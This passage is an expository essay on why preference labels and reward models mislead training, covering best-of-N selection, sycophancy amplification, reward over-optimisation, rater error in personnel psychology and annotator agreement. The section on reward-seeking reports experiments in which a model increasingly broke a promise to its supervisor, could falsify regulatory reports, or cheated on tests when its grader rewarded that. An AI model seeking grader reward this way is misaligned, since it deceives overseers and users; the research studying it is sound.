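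A quirk of one group can therefore behave like a shared bias. Quirks might cancel across hundreds of contractors, but in a dataset from only five, the reward model will learn whatever doesn't cancel. Developers can reduce this problem by recruiting from more groups, but that would do nothing about a bias that all the groups have.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators, and that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not preference labelling. The arithmetic does not depend on their hypothesis about strain and applies equally if annotators share a liking for long or flattering answers.

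### Picking the best of sixteen

A contaminated reward model does harm only when someone acts on its scores. The simplest way to act on them is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the reward for each of 16 responses is Q + B, where Q is the response's quality and B is a contaminant. Q and B are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.75. The reward then has a variance of 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25.

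The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's reward is therefore about 2.21 above average (1.77 × 1.25). This advantage divides between Q and B in proportion to their variances:

expected gain in Q = 2.21 × (1 ÷ 1.5625) = 1.41

expected gain in B = 2.21 × (0.5625 ÷ 1.5625) = 0.79

Selection still works, since the chosen response is clearly better than average. It would have been better than average by 1.77 if the reward had measured quality alone. A developer who treated the reward as a measure of quality alone would overestimate the improvement by more than half.

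Deficiency enters through a third variable, D, which is a quality that annotators do not rate, such as whether a piece of code is secure. Let D have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of −0.3 with Q and none with B. Each unit of Q then costs 0.3 units of D on average, so D falls by 0.42. If the developer removes the contaminant, selection acts on Q alone:

| Expected change in the chosen response | With the contaminant | Without it |
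|---|---|---|
| Rated quality, Q | +1.41 | +1.77 |
| Contaminant, B | +0.79 | 0 |
| Unrated quality, D | −0.42 | −0.53 |

Removing the contamination has increased the harm from deficiency, because the contaminant had been weakening selection on Q, which also weakened selection against D.

Removing contamination is still worthwhile. It raises Q by 0.35 and lowers D by 0.11, so it does harm overall only if a unit of D matters more than about 3.3 times as much as a unit of Q. If D does matter that much, the developer would do better to pick a response at random than to use either reward. If the correlation were positive, at +0.3, selecting on Q would also improve D, and the deficiency would do little damage. A developer who cleans up the labels therefore needs some idea of what the labels leave out and how it relates to what they contain.

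### The covariance condition

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training will make an unwanted behavior more common. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving far from the *base policy*, the model as it was before this stage. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number β represents optimisation pressure, and a weaker penalty means a higher β. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Then:

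change in the rate of agreement = covariance of g and e^(βr) ÷ mean of e^(βr)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The covariance and the mean here are over the responses that the base policy would write. The mean is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. Under weak pressure, the covariance is positive when agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections.

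For example, suppose the base policy agrees with mistaken users 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Optimisation raises the rate of agreement to 41 percent at β = 1 and to 76 percent at β = 4. The labels and the reward model are the same in both cases, but the developer optimises harder in the second. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, the rate at β = 4 would fall to about 5 percent.

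The small shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example can grow in the same way. A move from 50 to 53 percent corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12β), which is 1.13 at β = 1 but 3.3 at β = 10.

The condition also identifies biases that do no harm. If the base policy never agrees with a false claim, training has nothing to amplify. Annotators might favour whichever answer appears on the left, but if the software assigns sides at random, the reward model cannot learn this bias because nothing in the text indicates where an answer appeared. Brogden and Taylor made a similar point about rating biases that are unrelated to the tests.

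Average scores predict the policy's behavior less reliably as optimization pressure increases, because e^(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest scores. A few agreeing responses with very high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the labels. When the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that agreeing responses beat corrections. Log-odds are the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to a probability. An agreeing response can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. For example, if it beats nine corrections with 55 percent of the votes each time and loses to a tenth by 99 to 1, the average is about −0.28, so the reward model will favour correction.

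Balancing the annotators' opinions does not necessarily remove this kind of bias. Annotators may favor responses that agree with the user, whichever side of an issue the user takes. Their labels would then cancel out on the issue itself but still train the reward model to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

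Selecting for high scores naturally favours whichever group scores higher. The more informative finding is that gaps measured on one model's responses predicted the results for another's. The reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training does not always encourage agreement, though it can on balance. A model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version without that training.

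Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false claims, which is subtracted from the reward and is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. This requires a reliable detector of agreement. They acknowledge that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that optimising against it risks exploiting those mistakes.

### Over-optimisation

In the best-of-16 example, increasing N would always improve quality, though by less than the reward suggests. Real reward models behave worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimizing harder against a reward model.

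The measurement would have required many human labels, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as true quality, or "gold" scores, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised GPT-3 models against them, using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

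For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (a − c × d)

Here a and c are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. The gain peaks at d = a ÷ 2c and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels produced better gold scores. Penalizing divergence did not raise the peak and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

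The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as the better one. The decline came entirely from the smaller models' errors in predicting which response the gold model would score higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

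Random errors average out completely only with unlimited labels. In a finite dataset, some of the error remains in the trained reward model as a fixed error, and optimisation favours responses whose scores it raises. In practice, the labels also differ from what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main thing their experiment does not capture.

That work used models now several generations old. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and focuses on the number of labels, M. Its theory extends the best-of-16 arithmetic. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, so the labels can at best identify the highest of 2M draws. If the draws are normally distributed, that maximum grows only as the square root of log M. The distance the policy may move also limits the attainable gain, and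 the tighter of the two limits applies.

The experiments varied the number of labels, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached, with N up to 8,192. The peaks followed the predicted curve closely, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, this 500-fold increase in labels would raise it by only about 40 percent. Developers would therefore need very large increases in data to optimise harder safely.

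The gold standard in these tests is still a model, not people. The experimenters found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer does not have. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's own score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, so a developer cannot rely on it to detect the decline.

### Why optimising is harsher than selecting

Best-of-16 sampling is like an employer choosing one applicant from 16. With a fixed pool and roughly normal scores, selecting on a reward that correlates 0.8 with rated quality achieves 80 percent of the gain that a perfect measure would give. Under these conditions, any positive correlation helps, and contamination only reduces the benefit. Contamination does more harm when a policy is optimised against the reward, partly because optimisation can make a very rare flaw common.

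Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its reward without making it any better. The chance of finding at least one such response is 1.6 percent among 16 responses and 63 percent among 1,000. If all other responses have the same score, training to the ideal solution described by Shapira and colleagues makes the trick appear in 13 percent of responses at β = 0.5 and in 96 percent at β = 1. Yet only about two in every 1,000 pairs drawn at random before training would contain it. If the reward model misjudged all of those pairs, its accuracy on new labels would drop by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a validity check of the kind that employers use would almost certainly miss the flaw.

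Optimisation also changes the things the criterion measures. An employer's test leaves applicants largely as they were, so a correlation found among earlier applicants has a fair chance of holding for new ones. Training, however, produces responses that annotators have never seen. In an example from Gao and colleagues, length predicts quality among answers that are long because they are informative, but a policy that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information. The reward model's original correlation with quality then no longer applies.

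An employer who hires someone because of a misleading test score may notice the poor work and revise the test, but during policy training the reward model may be the only source of feedback for thousands of updates. Developers can pause training to collect new labels on the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k.

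Fresh labels work well against flaws that annotators can recognise. If padding annoys them, they will rate padded answers lower once they see them. But if annotators share a mistaken liking for some feature, they will keep favouring it, and the new labels will contain the same bias as the old ones.

### When the policy responds to its grader

The explanations so far rest on the assumption that training simply makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues later tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its output. They call this dependence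 *reward-seeking*.

When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model's ordinary behaviour cannot reveal whether it is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewarded something other than what users preferred. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, and users who prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the first used more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

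*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that an earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference. Models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing, so a change in style did not show whom they were following.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased during the run. The balance between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

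Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
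|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one model, up from 33 in its original version, and 15 points in the other, up from 2.

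The method has some support because it usually identified the right party when the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The finding that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents described an automated code grader, so the experiment does not show that training on human preference labels has the same effect.

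If the policy seeks reward, the covariance condition will understate the problem. That condition describes how training shifts the policy's responses to a given prompt according to the scores they receive. A reward-seeking policy could also act on information about its graders in situations where training had never rewarded the behaviour. For example, it might learn from published research that annotators favour confident answers, then sound confident in a field where its training data contained no such bias.

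## How much of a performance rating comes from the rater

Rating errors average out across raters unless the raters share them. Personnel psychologists have therefore tried to measure how much of a performance rating reflects the employee and how much reflects the rater. Their estimates of the employee's share range from about a tenth to about two thirds, and much of that spread exists because the studies averaged different things and counted different things as error.

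### Halo, leniency and central tendency

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of supposedly separate qualities rose and fell together. Raters seemed to decide that a person was generally good or generally inferior and then score every quality accordingly. Thorndike called this *halo*, a term that also covers one salient trait influencing the ratings of others.

Psychologists soon described other errors. *Leniency* is a tendency to rate people higher than their work deserves, and *severity* is the reverse. *Central tendency* is a reluctance to use either end of the scale.

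Researchers measured these errors inconsistently. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977. The articles broadly agreed on what halo is but used four different statistics to detect it. They used three for leniency and five for agreement between raters. Some researchers took a particular statistic as a sign of halo, while others took it as a sign that raters disagreed.

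The choice of statistic could decide a study's result. Saal and his colleagues had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form, an ordinary graphic scale and a more elaborate "mixed standard" scale. Of 16 comparisons between the forms, the graphic scale did better in nine, the mixed standard scale did better in five, and two showed no difference. Among the statistics for halo, the graphic scale did better on one and the mixed standard scale on two.

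Some of the statistics also rest on doubtful assumptions. Researchers usually diagnosed leniency when the average rating was above the middle of the scale. This assumes that the average employee deserves a middling score, although employers select and train people so that most will do better than that. The average can also hide leniency, because it may fall in the middle if half the supervisors are too generous and half are too harsh.

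Halo poses a similar problem because it can be partly accurate. An employee who scores high on accuracy, punctuality and teamwork may have made a strong overall impression on the supervisor, or may be good at all three. Conscientious people plausibly do better at many parts of a job, so even an accurate rater would give scores that are somewhat correlated. Saal and colleagues point out that when several raters judge only one person, no statistic can distinguish rating error from consistent performance.

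The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson distinguished two forms of halo. In the weak form, a rater's general impression fills gaps or settles ambiguous cases. In the strong form, it changes the judgement of a quality even when the rater has enough information to judge that quality separately. Demonstrating the strong form takes an experiment, such as showing raters the same report under the names of a popular and an unpopular colleague and comparing the accuracy scores.

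### Dividing a rating into parts

Lee Cronbach and others developed *generalizability theory* in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers use it to divide the variance in a set of ratings among its sources in a single analysis, instead of studying each error separately. Suppose three supervisors each rate the same three employees twice, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Supervisor X | Supervisor Y | Supervisor Z | Average |
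|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 8 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 7, 7 | 8, 6 | 3, 5 | 6 |
| Carl | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Ann's average score is one point above the overall average of 6. This is her *ratee effect*. The average score Supervisor X gives is also one point above 6, which is X's *rater effect*, or leniency. Adding both effects to 6 gives an expected score of 8 from X for Ann. X's two scores for her average 9, and the extra point is an *interaction*. X thinks better of Ann than her general standing and X's general leniency would suggest. X gave her 10 on one occasion and 8 on the other, and this unexplained variation is the *residual*.

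The 18 scores have a variance of 2.67, and in this invented example each of the four parts contributes 0.67, or 25 percent. Real studies use more people and adjust the calculation so that the estimates apply to employees and supervisors in general. They also usually include several dimensions of performance, which adds parts such as Ann's particular strength in teamwork.

The reliability calculated from the table depends on whether the same supervisors rate everyone. If they do, X's leniency raises all three employees' ratings equally and does not affect how they compare. The ratee's 25 percent is then divided by the 75 percent that comes from the ratee, the interaction and the residual, which gives a reliability of 0.33. If each employee has a different supervisor, as is common, leniency does affect the comparison, and the reliability falls to 0.25.

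Someone also has to decide which differences between raters are errors. If X supervises Ann's work with clients and Y supervises her paperwork, X may rate her higher because she is better with clients than at paperwork.

A preference label removes the rater effect, because one annotator judges both responses and general leniency cancels out. In the table, X is more generous than Z, but both put Ann two points ahead of Ben. The interaction does not cancel, which is why Y puts Ben a point ahead of Ann. Halo also remains, since an annotator who likes the tone of one response may think it more accurate as well.

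### What the studies found

In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one dataset and 2,142 in another. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions, and the managers also rated themselves. The tendencies of individual raters accounted for 62 percent of the variance in ratings in one dataset and 53 percent in the other. The managers' own performance accounted for far less, 21 and 25 percent. Those totals combine general performance (13 and 14 percent) with strengths on particular dimensions (8 and 11 percent).

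Hoffman and colleagues used a different statistical model and estimated an even smaller share for the ratee, 3.5 percent for general performance and 7.1 percent for particular dimensions. They attributed 22 percent to outlooks shared among bosses, among peers or among subordinates.

In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier studies had mixed some of these parts together. For example, a study with only one boss per manager cannot separate that boss's quirks from an outlook common to bosses. They therefore estimated all the parts at once in two samples, one of 392 managers at a British manufacturer, with 1,495 raters, and one of 342 managers at various firms, with 2,636 raters.

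In the manufacturing sample, the ratee effect accounted for 20 percent of the relevant variance in answers to single questions, 27 percent after averaging the answers into dimension scores, and 30 percent after averaging across raters of the same type. In the other sample, the figures were 20, 38 and 39 percent. A manager's standing with a particular type of rater accounted for another 10 to 28 percent, depending on the sample and the averaging.

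Specific dimensions such as teamwork or motivation accounted for under 3 percent, although broad groups of dimensions accounted for about 10 percent in the second sample. Jackson and colleagues suggest that raters may have changed little in the century since Thorndike described them as "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". Their data are also consistent with managers really being good or bad at most things.

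In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, the same team (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues) reanalysed the supervisors' ratings alone. The ratee's share was about 28 percent for dimension scores and rose to between 46 and 50 percent when they averaged each manager's scores over all questions, dimensions and supervisors. So the ratee's share of ratings from a single project ranged from 20 to 50 percent. Averaging explains part of the increase, because it cancels out quirks in individual scores. Using only supervisors also contributes, because an outlook that all supervisors share can no longer be separated from the ratee effect and is counted as part of it.

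Most reliability studies simply correlate two supervisors' scores instead of dividing ratings in this way. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt published the best-known estimate in 1996, a mean of 0.52 across 40 samples totaling 14,650 people. Shen and colleagues list five other estimates, ranging from 0.45 to 0.60.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and finds a higher reliability, 0.65, using a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. It finds a lower reliability for managers (0.57) than for other employees (0.68), and recommends against using one average for every job. The figure for managers is the better comparison for Scullen's and Jackson's studies, which included only managers.

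This narrows the gap between the two kinds of study but doesn't close it. The reliability of about 0.50 in the supervisor reanalysis was for the average of ratings from roughly two supervisors. If a single supervisor's rating had a reliability of 0.57, the average of two ratings should have a reliability of about 0.73. Supervisors in these two samples evidently agreed less than we would expect from the meta-analysis.

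### Correcting for disagreement

These numbers matter in practice because psychologists use them to adjust the apparent validity of hiring tests. Noise in a rating weakens its correlation with any test, and the standard correction reverses this:

corrected validity = observed validity ÷ √(reliability of the rating)

In the table that Shen and colleagues reproduce, tests of general mental ability correlate 0.37 with supervisors' ratings before correction for unreliability in the ratings. Correcting with a reliability of 0.52 raises the correlation to 0.51. A reliability of 0.65 would raise it only to 0.46.

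LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, object to making the correction when reliability is so low. Older studies had suggested that tests explained at most about 16 percent of the variance in job performance, while newer ones put the figure for a single test at 16 to 36 percent. LeBreton and colleagues attribute much of this apparent progress to a "dumbing down of the standards" for acceptable reliability. They would not trust a hiring test if half its variance were error, and they see no reason to accept that much error in the ratings used to judge the test.

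They support the objection by correcting several tests at once and calculating how much the tests explain together. In Shen's table, the corrected validities are 0.51 for tests of mental ability, 0.54 for work samples, 0.41 for integrity tests and 0.51 for structured interviews. If these four measures had nothing in common, they would jointly explain 98 percent of the differences in performance, leaving almost nothing to be explained by training, health, colleagues or luck.

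Shen and colleagues reply that the measures overlap considerably, so one cannot simply add up what each explains. Integrity tests, for example, mostly measure conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Shen and colleagues also argue, much as Gottfredson does, that the correction multiplies every validity by the same number, so it does not change which test an employer would pick.

Their point about ranking is correct, but LeBreton's complaint is mainly about size, which an employer needs to know to decide whether testing is worth the cost. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that whether to correct depends on the purpose. The correction estimates how well a test would predict the average opinion of a very large number of similar supervisors. Someone who wants to predict one particular supervisor's rating should not use it, because that supervisor's quirks are part of what they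 are predicting.

A large correction to a correlation can come mainly from something other than unreliable ratings. In one much-disputed case, psychologists corrected an observed correlation of 0.23 between mental ability and performance to 0.88 for highly complex jobs. With a reliability of 0.52, correcting for disagreement between raters would raise 0.23 only to 0.32. Most of the remaining increase comes from adjusting for employers having already turned away low scorers.

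### The 25 percent ceiling

In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) distrust such corrections. An applicant takes a selection test before meeting the supervisor who will later rate them, so the test cannot predict that supervisor's leniency or personal preferences. The researchers therefore conclude that psychologists should compare the variance a test explains with the ratee's share of the variance in ratings, which they estimate at roughly 25 percent.

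A combination of mental ability tests, structured interviews, personality questionnaires and measures of emotional intelligence explained 16.4 percent of the variance in performance ratings. Foster and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 25 percent, which means the combination explained 66 percent of the variance that tests could predict. They infer that new tests have little room to improve on old ones, and that researchers would learn more by studying raters, for example by recording which supervisors are habitually lenient.

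The ceiling rests partly on Scullen's 21 to 25 percent and Jackson's 20 to 30 percent. The article that set it several times prints "rater" where it means "ratee", but Jackson's tables confirm that the figure is the ratee's share. Jackson's range comes from the manufacturing sample alone, and the other sample reached 39 percent.

The result depends heavily on which ceiling one chooses:

| Assumed share belonging to the ratee | Where the figure comes from | Portion of that share the tests explain |
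|---|---|---|
| 25% | Foster and colleagues' ceiling | 66% |
| 30% | Jackson's manufacturing sample, after averaging | 55% |
| 52% | 1996 meta-analysis of supervisors | 32% |
| 65% | 2024 meta-analysis of supervisors | 25% |

Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, object that no meta-analysis supports the 25 percent figure, which comes from a handful of studies with different designs. They also show that the method is equivalent to the usual correction. A test with an observed validity of 0.30 explains 9 percent of the variance in ratings, and 9 is 36 percent of 25. Correcting 0.30 with a reliability of 0.25 gives 0.60, which squared is also 36 percent. Foster and colleagues' correction is therefore larger than the usual one, which they reject as extravagant.

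Oh and Le add that the method can produce impossible results. A test that correlated 0.60 with ratings would explain 144 percent of the variance due to the ratee. Such a correlation would contradict the ceiling, because it could not occur if only a quarter of the variance were due to the ratee and the test predicted nothing else. None of the methods in Shen's table has an uncorrected validity above 0.39, so the example does not refute the ceiling in practice.

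Ozkum (2024), in *Do selection tests “really” work better than we think they do?*, questions the assumption that tests predict only the ratee component of a rating. In a simulation of 1,000 employees, the same set of tests explained 9.8 percent of that component, while Foster's method implied 56 percent. But Ozkum generated the test scores from the overall rating, which did not restrict them to predicting the ratee component. He also mislabelled some of Jackson's other components. The simulation shows that Foster's answer depends on the assumption, but it gives no reason to think the assumption is false.

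There is reason to think the assumption is roughly true. Interactions between employee and supervisor, by definition, average to zero for each employee across all possible supervisors. If firms assign employees to supervisors at random, a test taken before hiring cannot systematically predict these interactions. The assumption fails if a firm sends its highest scorers to its most demanding managers, because the scores would then predict which employees get harsh raters.

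Oh and Le's objection to the number is therefore more serious than Ozkum's objection to the principle. In most validation studies the rater is a supervisor, so the ceiling should come from supervisors' ratings, averaged as they were in the study. The 25 percent figure comes largely from studies that also included peers and subordinates, and is probably too low for this purpose.

### What raters agree on

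These calculations all count the variance that raters share as performance, or at least as the best available estimate of it. But raters who share a prejudice also agree with each other, and Foster and colleagues concede that this would increase both the ratee effect and the correlation between raters.

Suppose that 32 percent of the variance in a supervisor's ratings reflects performance, 20 percent reflects a dislike of regional accents that all supervisors at the firm share, and 48 percent reflects individual quirks and chance. Accent is unrelated to performance. Two supervisors' ratings would correlate 0.52, as in the 1996 meta-analysis.

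A perfect test of performance would correlate 0.57 with these ratings, and the usual correction would raise that to 0.78. A measure of accent would correlate 0.45 with them, or 0.62 after correction, which is higher than the validity of any hiring method in Shen's table. Averaging the ratings of three supervisors would raise their reliability to 0.76, but it would also raise the share of variance due to accent from 20 to 29 percent.

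Researchers do not know how large the shared bias is in real ratings. Saal and colleagues cite some evidence that it exists. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Walter Borman, training raters to avoid halo reduced the agreement between them while apparently making their ratings more accurate. If that is right, some of their earlier agreement came from shared halo.

Variance that raters do not share could also reflect real performance, since supervisors may see different parts of an employee's work. Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate this effect using data from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates perform several simulated tasks. Differences in how candidates did from one task to another accounted for 34 to 38 percent of the variance in those ratings. When the researchers counted the same percentage of the systematic rater variance in supervisors' overall ratings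 as real performance, the reliability of those ratings rose from about 0.50 to as much as 0.69.

This shows how much reliability depends on the classification, but is weak evidence about the right answer. Assessment centres choose tasks that differ from one another, whereas two supervisors may see much the same work. Jackson and colleagues also applied the borrowed percentage to the part of the variance due to raters, although it was originally a share of all the variance in assessment-centre ratings.

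Kevin Murphy argued in 2008 that ratings are probably only weakly related to performance. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, he distinguished three models. The simplest treats a rating as performance plus error, which is the view behind the usual correction. Another adds systematic influences such as the rater's memory, the job and the design of the form. In the third, these influences affect the rating through the rater's goals. A supervisor may know that someone's work is poor and still rate it highly, to avoid a quarrel or to get them a pay rise.

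Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defended the simplest model in 2000. They argued that the correlation between raters already accounts for leniency, halo, passing moods and random mistakes, because each of these lowers it. This works for errors specific to one rater, but halo that supervisors share raises the correlation, as do shared goals such as protecting a popular colleague.

Deciding between these positions requires evidence from outside the ratings. Navy fighter pilots with better ratings tended to have fewer accidents and other incidents, which is a little evidence that ratings reflect something about the person rated. Hiring tests also predict ratings, which is further evidence. But if supervisors are impressed by articulate people, their ratings could correlate with mental ability even in jobs where mental ability makes no difference to the work.

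The same ambiguity affects the evidence that different types of rater have their own valid perspectives. *Disentangling the meaning of multisource performance rating source and dimension factors* compared those perspectives with managers' personality, intelligence and assessment-centre scores. The correlations varied with the type of rater, which the study interprets as a sign of substance rather than bias. That interpretation is reasonable for the assessment-centre scores, although those also come from raters. The personality results are more ambiguous, because personality may affect how well managers do their jobs or only how much their subordinates like them.

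## How stable preference labels are

When two annotators choose different answers, they may hold lasting, opposed views, or either of them might choose differently if asked again. How often annotators agree with each other does not distinguish the two cases, so developers also need to know how often annotators repeat their own earlier choices.

### Two kinds of agreement

A 60 to 40 split over the two answers about lending money to a brother can arise because every annotator is undecided and picks the more popular answer 60 percent of the time, or because 60 percent of annotators are committed to one answer and 40 percent to the other. In both cases, two annotators drawn at random disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But when annotators see the same pair twice, undecided annotators contradict themselves 48 percent of the time, while committed ones never do.

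Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general result. If every label is an anonymous forced choice between two answers, no quantity of labels can separate lasting disagreement from momentary wavering. Nor can it reveal annotators who had no preference and picked an answer only because the form required one. Repeated labels from the same people solve the first problem:

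disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ ÷ 2

If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, τ is the variance across annotators of the average each would reach over many repetitions. It is 0 for the undecided group above and 0.96 for the committed one. If annotators contradicted each other 48 percent of the time and themselves 32 percent of the time, the difference of 16 points, a third of the disagreement between annotators, would be lasting. A "no preference" button solves the second problem by letting annotators report that they have no view.

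The formula assumes that only an annotator's lasting view links their two answers. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more decided than they are. Estimating τ for a single pair of responses takes many repeats, although a developer can average over a dataset. With a thousand independent repeats, a developer could estimate the rate of self-contradiction to within about three percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, and they do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth preserving.

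### Agreement between annotators

Most preference datasets report only agreement between annotators. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators of HH-RLHF, an influential early dataset the company released in 2022, on 63 percent of comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 new people judge pairs from that dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1 percent of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent agreement among three doctoral students who compared responses in Chinese, higher than the 60 to 75 percent in earlier work.

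Many recent datasets report Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each side wins half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, so 63 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.26. When nearly all labels are the same, kappa can be low despite almost perfect agreement. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator approved all 200 items in a quality check and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but their kappa was zero because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5 percent. *Frankentext* (2025) found raw agreement of 67 to 97 percent alongside low kappas and correlations, for the same reason.

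Cleaning the data also changes measured agreement a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, including those that developers usually discard. Kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 for a newer dataset, but they collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons on which even those three were far apart.

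Keeping only the most similar labels can inflate measured agreement. Among five annotators choosing between two options, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels would give perfect agreement even if everyone had chosen at random. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference, which uses a six-point scale, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar filtering together with human review raised the kappa for helpfulness scores from 0.465 to 0.706.

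None of these figures can be set directly beside the correlations of 0.52 and 0.65 that meta-analyses report for supervisors' ratings. A correlation uses the full range of scores and has no 50 percent floor. A rough conversion is possible if scores follow a normal distribution and each supervisor says which of two randomly chosen employees is better:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

With the angle in radians, the formula converts a correlation of 0.52 to 67 percent agreement and one of 0.65 to about 73 percent, so early preference labels were roughly as reliable as job ratings. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes randomly chosen employees, whereas two answers from similar models may be much closer in quality, and close pairs are harder to agree on. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and reached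 a kappa of 0.52 overall, but 0.78 on one set of easier comparisons. Agreement therefore depends on the chosen pairs as well as on the annotators.

### Asking the same annotator again

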